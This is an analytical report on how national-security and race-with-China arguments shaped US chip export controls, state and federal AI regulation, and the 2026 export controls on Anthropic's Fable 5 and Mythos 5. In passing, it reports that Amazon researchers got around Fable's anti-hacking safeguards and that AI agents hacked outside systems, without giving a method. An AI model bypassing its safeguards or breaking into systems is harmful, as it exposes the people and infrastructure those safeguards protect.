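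The new Commerce rule addressed the rental of chips abroad, which Patel had described almost two years earlier. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere now needs a licence for chips if it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H200s at 15,800 points each. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

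When the bureau announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign of a split within the government and thought that officials had stretched their authority. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The rule is a better candidate for an extraordinary measure than the 2022 rules, because officials acted without the law they had seemed to think they needed. But the threat they cited was old. Chinese companies had been renting these chips for years, so the scandal explains the timing better than any change in the danger does.

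Differences between the bills explain part of the contrast with 2025. GAIN AI would have interfered with sales that the White House wanted. AI Overwatch, as described in early December, mainly bans Blackwell chips, which Trump had repeatedly said China should not have. In January the bill had a two-year Blackwell ban, and a version that circulated in November would have banned the most advanced chips permanently. The 18-month version requires the president to give up less, which may be why it survived.

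### Applying the four tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security cited national security when it tightened controls in 2022, 2023 and November 2026, and it attached security conditions when it loosened them in January 2026. Its language stayed too similar to explain why the policy changed direction. The language of presidential advisers did change, from Sullivan's talk of keeping a lead to Lutnick's talk of winning customers, and policy changed with it. But the president, the officials and Nvidia's access to the White House had changed as well.

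The evidence that officials acted on a belief about the threat is strongest for 2022 and 2023. In those years officials accepted a cost to American companies, set limits that roughly matched the danger they described, and revised those limits when Nvidia got around them. The evidence is weakest for the H200, where the limits matched the products for sale.

Commercial interest and bargaining together explain the 2025 decisions much better than threat framing does. Huang met Trump before the H20 reversal and again before the H200 approval, and Bessent openly described the H20 as something to trade. Bargaining does not explain the remote-access rule of November 2026, however. Officials issued it three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when a government that was trading away controls would have held back. A scandal that made inaction embarrassing explains the rule better.

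It is harder to establish whether an audience changed its mind. Mast's committee was already almost unanimous before the scandal. Only a few Republican leaders changed their behaviour, and they may already have thought chip sales were dangerous but not worth a fight with Trump and Nvidia. Nobody recorded their private views before and after the scandal.

Threat framing still mattered to the 2026 bills. A chief executive's relationship with a customer's employee would normally be a matter for the company's board. It became a reason to change export law because legislators already saw Nvidia's chips as a security issue and had three bills ready. Framing alone had not been enough in December 2025 or July 2026, but without it Congress would probably have responded to the scandal differently, or not at all.

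### Do bills that mention China pass more often?

One pair of defence bills is a small sample. A more general test would compare many bills that invoke China with similar bills that don't, but no published study appears to have done this for AI or chips.

Simply counting the bills that passed would be misleading. If AI Overwatch becomes law inside the defence bill, a database of legislation could still record Mast's original bill as never having passed. Sponsors also choose their arguments to suit their audience. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, promoted the Chip Security Act as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. If sponsors mention China mostly in bills that were already popular, those bills will pass more often even if the mention makes no difference.

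Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing the measures that legislators tried to attach to a single defence bill, and recording which mentioned China and which a powerful company opposed. For example, MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that negotiators on the 2025 bill kept new limits on American investment in Chinese technology but dropped GAIN AI. Supporters had defended both measures as ways to stay ahead of China, but Nvidia had fought only GAIN AI.

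## Whether race framing has weakened AI regulation in the United States

In December 2025, negotiators dropped GAIN AI from the defence bill and left out a measure that would have overridden state AI laws. Supporters of both had argued that America needed them to stay ahead of China. The race argument therefore failed to secure either a measure against Nvidia's interests or one that favoured AI developers.

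The race argument has usually failed in legislatures. Since 2024, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted safety laws for frontier models, and Congress has repeatedly declined to override them. The argument has had more success in the White House, where Trump and his advisers have used it to justify attacking state laws, postponing a review of new models and letting companies police themselves.

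### California and New York

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's safety bill for the largest AI models. The bill's opponents had used the race argument, and the veto looks at first like a success for that argument.

Newsom's (2024) veto message gives this reading little support. He never mentioned China, and the only race he described was one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that a state has no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

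Newsom did care about competition and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have endangered California's place as "the global hub of innovation". But a company that left California for Texas would still be American, so this worry has little to do with a race between countries.

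Newsom's public message did not mention the danger of losing to China, which is modest evidence that the argument didn't decide the matter. A governor can leave his real reasons out of such a message, but Newsom had little motive to hide this one, because it would have sounded more patriotic than a complaint about which models the bill covered.

Newsom's stated reason isn't entirely convincing either, because on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which also targets the largest models. The bills differ more in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut their models down, while SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The burden on developers seems to have mattered more to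 Newsom than which models were covered, and ordinary industry lobbying explains that at least as well as fear of China does.

New York's RAISE Act faced the race argument more directly. State Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the act, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That November, the leaders of Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees financed by AI investors, said that laws like it would help China win the race. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, about a week after Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. Before signing, she negotiated lower fines and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. She presented the result as a common standard for the two states while the federal government lagged behind. The changes partly addressed the industry's complaint about conflicting state rules while keeping regulation in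 place.

Illinois has since required safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If race framing has weakened state laws, it has done so by reducing what they require during negotiations, where its influence is hard to separate from that of the industry's other objections.

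### Attempts to override the states

The most ambitious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House of Representatives approved it in May 2025 as part of a much larger tax and spending bill, which passed by one vote, so the result is weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium. Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where he had already argued for light rules by comparing the United States with China and Europe.

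Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, stopped the provision to preempt state AI laws. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes how she forced a vote on removing the provision, which passed 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition because Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, but he would not have given in if he had had the votes. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to leave the states their powers.

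Trump tried again in November 2025, asking Congress to put a single federal standard in the defence bill or pass it separately. He warned that China would easily catch up if 50 states kept their own rules. Republican leaders in the House could not find enough support and said they would look for another bill to put it in.

In December he signed an executive order instead. It couldn't cancel state laws, so it relied on pressuring states. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to a separate effort by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws.

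In March 2026, when the White House published a framework for the federal law it wanted, David Sacks said the order was a response to 50 different sets of state rules that threatened to stifle innovation and "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Associated Press. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their products. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and decide where companies could build data centres.

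The framework began with child protection and also promised to restrain electricity costs. Neil Chilson, a Republican former official who supports preemption, thought the White House was trying "to build a larger tent". These concessions show that objections about child safety and electricity costs had been persuading legislators. If legislators had found the race argument persuasive, the White House would have had less need to offer them child protection.

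Even with those concessions, preemption divided Republicans. A Texas law passed with bipartisan support requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and forbids the development of AI that encourages suicide. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told the Associated Press that a federal law following the framework could override parts of the Texas law. Newsom's office accused Trump of trying to gut laws that keep Californians safe.

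Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said at a May 2026 discussion that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports. Connecticut's legislature had passed another AI bill that month, with support from both parties.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, it offered federal safety rules, which the 2025 moratorium lacked.

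Those rules applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through events such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Licensed independent auditors with full access to the company's records and staff would check compliance every six months. A developer that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

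The sponsors cited leadership in AI as one reason among several. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte spoke of promoting innovation, protecting Americans and ensuring that the country "continues to lead the world in AI". Trahan said the draft would address threats to national security, safety and jobs without smothering innovation. This is closer to ordinary politics than to race framing, because both sponsors were weighing speed against other goals.

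Whether the draft would have weakened regulation depends on what the states would otherwise have done. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Its audit requirement was stronger than anything in SB 53, but the audits and transparency rules were to expire with the preemption after three years unless Congress renewed them. Until then, no state could respond to a new danger in how companies build AI. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor on state regulation into a federal ceiling.

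The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the same two authors as the draft, and Crowell & Moring says it includes internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. This overlap suggests that the bill is probably the draft's successor, as the sponsors had said they would gather comments before formally introducing a bill.

By December 2026 neither chamber had passed the act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without her co-author, Obernolte. Her new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, making those rules a minimum rather than a maximum. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Unless the act passes before the current Congress ends in early January, she will have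 to introduce it again.

Each proposal to preempt state AI laws has been narrower than the last. The first would have preempted them for ten years without imposing federal duties, the second for three years with audits, and the third would leave stricter state laws in place. The race with China was at least as prominent in 2026 as in 2025, but it didn't stop the proposals from narrowing.

### Trump's orders on frontier models

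On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, including its requirement that developers report on their largest models. He didn't need Congress to do this. Three days later he ordered a new policy to preserve America's global dominance in AI. The race was only one reason for the repeal, which the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform because it believed Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

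A clearer case came in May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May, but he called the ceremony off. Fortune (2026) reported that he was concerned the policy could weaken America's lead in AI. Less than two weeks later, he signed an order that let the government check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed to take part.

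It is uncertain how much the delay weakened the order. Fortune said the difference between the two versions was not immediately clear, while Broadband Breakfast described the June order as a retreat from stricter oversight. The version Trump refused to sign would not have created a licensing system either.

Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the May order. Its unnamed sources said they succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted AI to develop faster, including some at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. The reviews would have covered companies run by Musk and Zuckerberg, as well as OpenAI, which supported the order. Trump may have believed that reviews would help China, but he also heard objections from people with a great deal of money at stake.

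### The White House Accord

By September 2026 AI agents had hacked into outside computer systems, and several executives, including Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development. Trump invited the heads of the largest technology companies to lunch on 29 September. He and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

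Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and to fix problems.
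3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other layers and see that the company acts on them.

The accord's text is framed almost entirely around risk. It covers safeguards against possible harms and mentions no rival to beat. Trump used race framing to explain why he would not go further. A week before the signing, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). On the day of the signing, he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, as Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* recounts, and argued that the industry should largely regulate itself. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that he also promised never to "stifle the growth"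 of the technology.

The Accord doesn't penalise companies that ignore it. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). The signatories accepted only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one could still face action under consumer protection law, which forbids deceiving customers.

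Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy so that America continues to lead. The force was announced on 4 October and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

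The Accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on board committees is weaker still, since the White House said companies "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

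The June draft would have required licensed auditors to inspect each company every six months, with a right to see everything, and would have penalised companies that broke the rules. The voluntary Accord omits these requirements and lets each company write its own standards and choose its own auditor.

Race framing may explain why Trump stopped short of legislation, but a president can prefer voluntary promises for other reasons. Biden obtained safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, when his administration mostly described AI in terms of risk. He imposed the reporting requirement a month after the second set, whereas Trump's officials have so far added only dates.

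### Money and voters in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Leading the Future, which wanted a light national law in place of state rules, raised $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Carson, the critic of the June draft, co-founded a rival network, Public First, which supported stricter regulation and got about half of its $80 million from Anthropic.

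NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results soon after the vote of 3 November:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% against 59%), but it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

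The network's best result came in June, when Bores lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone doesn't explain his defeat. The victory also hurt the network, because it mobilised supporters of regulation and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

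In the general election, the network and a linked group spent an estimated $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) to $4.8 million (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*) on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, win House seats.

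None of this measures the effect of the China argument very well. Leading the Future's leaders had used the argument against the RAISE Act, but Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* attributes to unnamed critics the claim that such rules could cede growth to China. In that article, Leading the Future's strategist spoke about innovation and a national framework. Political groups often advertise on whatever will hurt an opponent most, so voters in these districts may have heard little about China. The argument was probably meant more for donors and legislators than for voters.

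Voters didn't favour deregulation anyway. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because that question combined AI with data centres, the figure also counts people concerned mainly about electricity bills. Democrats won both houses for many reasons, and the poll doesn't show that AI decided the result.

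Campaign money didn't reliably change politicians' positions either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to a more dependable source of influence, the 60 votes a law needs in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. But blocking a federal law does not remove SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If the industry wants to preempt them, it needs Congress to act, and it now faces the same obstacles.

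### Applying the four tests

The cases below are in rough order of date.

| Measure | Who made the race argument | Outcome | Main reasons decision-makers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Industry opponents | Vetoed | It targeted a model's size and ignored its use |
| Ten-year moratorium | Cruz | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Children, artists and the powers of states |
| SB 53 | Opponents of state laws generally | Signed | Safety rules and a thriving industry are compatible |
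| Preemption in the defence bill | Trump | Left out | Too little support; leaders wanted another bill |
| Order against state laws | Sacks and Trump | Signed | Differing state rules endanger America's lead |
| RAISE Act | Leading the Future | Signed with weaker terms | A common standard with California |
| Review of frontier models | Trump, after lobbying by executives | Postponed, then signed as a voluntary scheme | The first version could dull America's edge |
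| Accord | Trump | Signed, voluntary | Growth and the lead, with companies policing themselves |

The executive branch has repeatedly cited the AI race as a reason for its policies, but its use of that argument doesn't closely match changes in policy. Trump used much the same race language when he scrapped Biden's reporting rule in 2025 and when he obtained promises of outside audits in 2026, so the language can't explain the move towards more oversight. The hacking incidents and the company executives' own warnings explain it better, though the race argument may have limited how far Trump went.

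The postponed order of May 2026 is the best evidence that race framing made a difference. Trump was about to sign a measure his own administration had prepared, but postponed it after hearing that it could make America lose its lead. This reversal is stronger evidence than a speech defending something he had always wanted to do. But the warning came from executives with direct access to the White House, and nobody can say whether he would have heeded it from someone with less money and influence.

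Federalism and child safety explain the votes in Congress much better than race framing does. They account for why a conservative senator from Tennessee led the fight against a Republican proposal, why Republican governors joined that fight, and why the White House put children first in its 2026 framework. Industry money is a poor explanation for why preemption failed, at least in 2025, when the largest companies wanted preemption and Republicans controlled both houses. Industry money more easily explains the weakening of the RAISE Act and the delay in May.

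There is also no sign that the race argument changed legislators' minds. Obernolte and Trahan attracted support from both parties by adding duties for developers, and most of the movement since then has been towards stronger rules. Trump's acceptance of the argument was enough for an executive order or a voluntary accord, but preemption needed support in Congress, which the argument never won.

The race argument might have had a less visible effect, by discouraging Congress from passing its own safety rules. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026, and members who fear losing to China have a reason not to pass one. But Congress has also debated a general privacy law for decades without passing one, often because of the same dispute over whether to override state laws, and for most of that time hardly anyone was talking about a race with China.

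## What happened when the United States put export controls on AI models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for reviewing advanced AI models before release. Ten days later his Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for customers everywhere. Officials cited national security to stop Anthropic from selling its best products, although Trump's advisers had usually cited the race with China as a reason to leave AI developers alone.

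### The voluntary system

Trump began the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily show these models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

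BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft Trump refused to sign in May gave the government a preview period of up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The postponement therefore shortened the preview period by up to two-thirds, although Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the draft and the signed order nearly identical.

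A clause in the order stopped officials from using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licensing system, but they kept whatever powers they had under other laws.

### Eighteen days in June

Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, before Anthropic added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

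Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was only for vetted partners. On 11 June Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Jassy added that other companies' frontier models worried him too.

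The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

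Lutnick required a licence to provide either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans as well.

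On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him citing "significant progress" and reserving the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

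Officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, but published no test for deciding when it had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. Only the filter and the warnings relate directly to the weakness Amazon reported. The other promises gave the government a larger role in future releases.

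The pressure on OpenAI was less formal. On 26 June, the company said it would first release GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two parts of export law. One, in the 2018 export control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had used the same kind of letter to stop chip sales in 2022.

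Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal theory behind the controls new in two respects. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The controls turned a provision about military intelligence in particular countries into a worldwide licence requirement. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

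Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access gives away the technology, which the Commerce Department might make because rivals can copy a model through distillation. But export rules exempt the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

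Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. He found the framework at least plausible, especially for outputs that could help someone build cyberattack tools, but doubted that it covered all use of a model by foreigners. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. In November, Commerce took a similar legal step when it restricted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

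### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk"

Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government over who controls its models. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

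Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statute in that case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which doesn't describe a supplier openly enforcing its terms. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader statute that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product. The majority said the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A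 Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge didn't think the law was meant to cover honest enforcement of restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

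### The elements of a securitisation

Several people made the securitising move. Jassy and the NSA raised the alarm inside the government, and Lutnick signed the letter. But the letter was confidential and gave no reasons, so it is a poor example of a speech act, because an audience had nothing to accept or reject. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, made the public case a day later, writing that the weakness could let people operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic's own warnings had helped to make the threat believable. Sacks pointed out that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

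The referent object was American national security, specifically the computer systems that banks and other essential services depend on. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Such attacks are a serious danger, but none of the officials quoted at the time said that the country's survival was at stake, which the strict definition of securitisation requires.

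The audience that mattered was a handful of officials, and Congress had no vote. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence and procedures he had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

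In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the private licensing letter used to control access to an AI model had not gone through interagency review, and that such letters didn't require it (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which help decide on ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal say. Officials also skipped public comment and bypassed the voluntary system that Trump had just ordered but agencies had not yet built. Private licensing letters were already routine, but using one to control access to an AI model was extraordinary.

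Judges can also be an audience for security claims. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing financial harm to one company against interference with military purchasing "during an active military conflict". The security claim was enough to keep the designation in force before the court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

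The national security claim mattered in June even if it persuaded nobody new, because without it Commerce would have had no obvious legal way to act that evening. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier models, and Trump's order created no power to block one.

### The case that it was a safety measure

The administration's defenders can give a simpler account, in which officials learned of a weakness in a powerful product, asked the company to fix or withdraw it, and imposed controls when the company refused. They eased the controls in stages and ended them after 18 days, once there was a better filter. Fortune (2026) reported that officials called the controls a last resort and that Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

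The quick reversal is good evidence for this reading, because officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the controls much longer. But securitisation theory doesn't require an emergency measure to last, and a government can sincerely want safety while bypassing ordinary procedures.

The evidence about the weakness is less favourable to the government. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including its own and OpenAI's, could do everything described in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic also says that government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the old ones probably did not create an emergency. Anthropic is an interested party, and it was Anthropic that showed Moussouris the report, but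 the government has published no technical evidence of its own.

The restrictions fit a fear of foreign access better than a fear of one weakness in Fable. The letter would have let an American criminal use Fable but not a British hospital. It also covered Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards anyway and was available only to vetted organisations. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would explain both the limits on foreigners and the inclusion of Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't mentioned this when discussing the weakness in Fable. Another, simpler explanation for the limits is that export law covers only exports and foreigners. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw both models completely.

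Retaliation may have played a part. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, though he didn't issue them. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That distinction is reasonable for the model as a whole, but harder to defend if the weakness exposed only abilities that less capable models already had.

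### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* while the controls were in force. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects to a few people deciding in private who may use it. She predicts three consequences.

The first is fragmentation, in which companies and governments set different terms of access without shared, published criteria. Events already fitted this prediction, since OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. However, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard weakness is. The scale is based on how much the weakness adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to find and use. It would have been useful in June, when the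 two sides disagreed about how serious a weakness was. But the September Accord still lets each company write its own standards.

Hurel also expects exclusion to push foreign users towards domestic or Chinese models, because Washington can cut off their access to American ones overnight. Anthropic's first approved users after the shutdown were American organisations, and at the end of June it was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its foreign partners. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, says the episode angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. But Fable's worldwide return removed the most immediate reason to switch. The European and British plans for home-grown AI that Hurel mentions also came too soon after the shutdown to be well explained by it.

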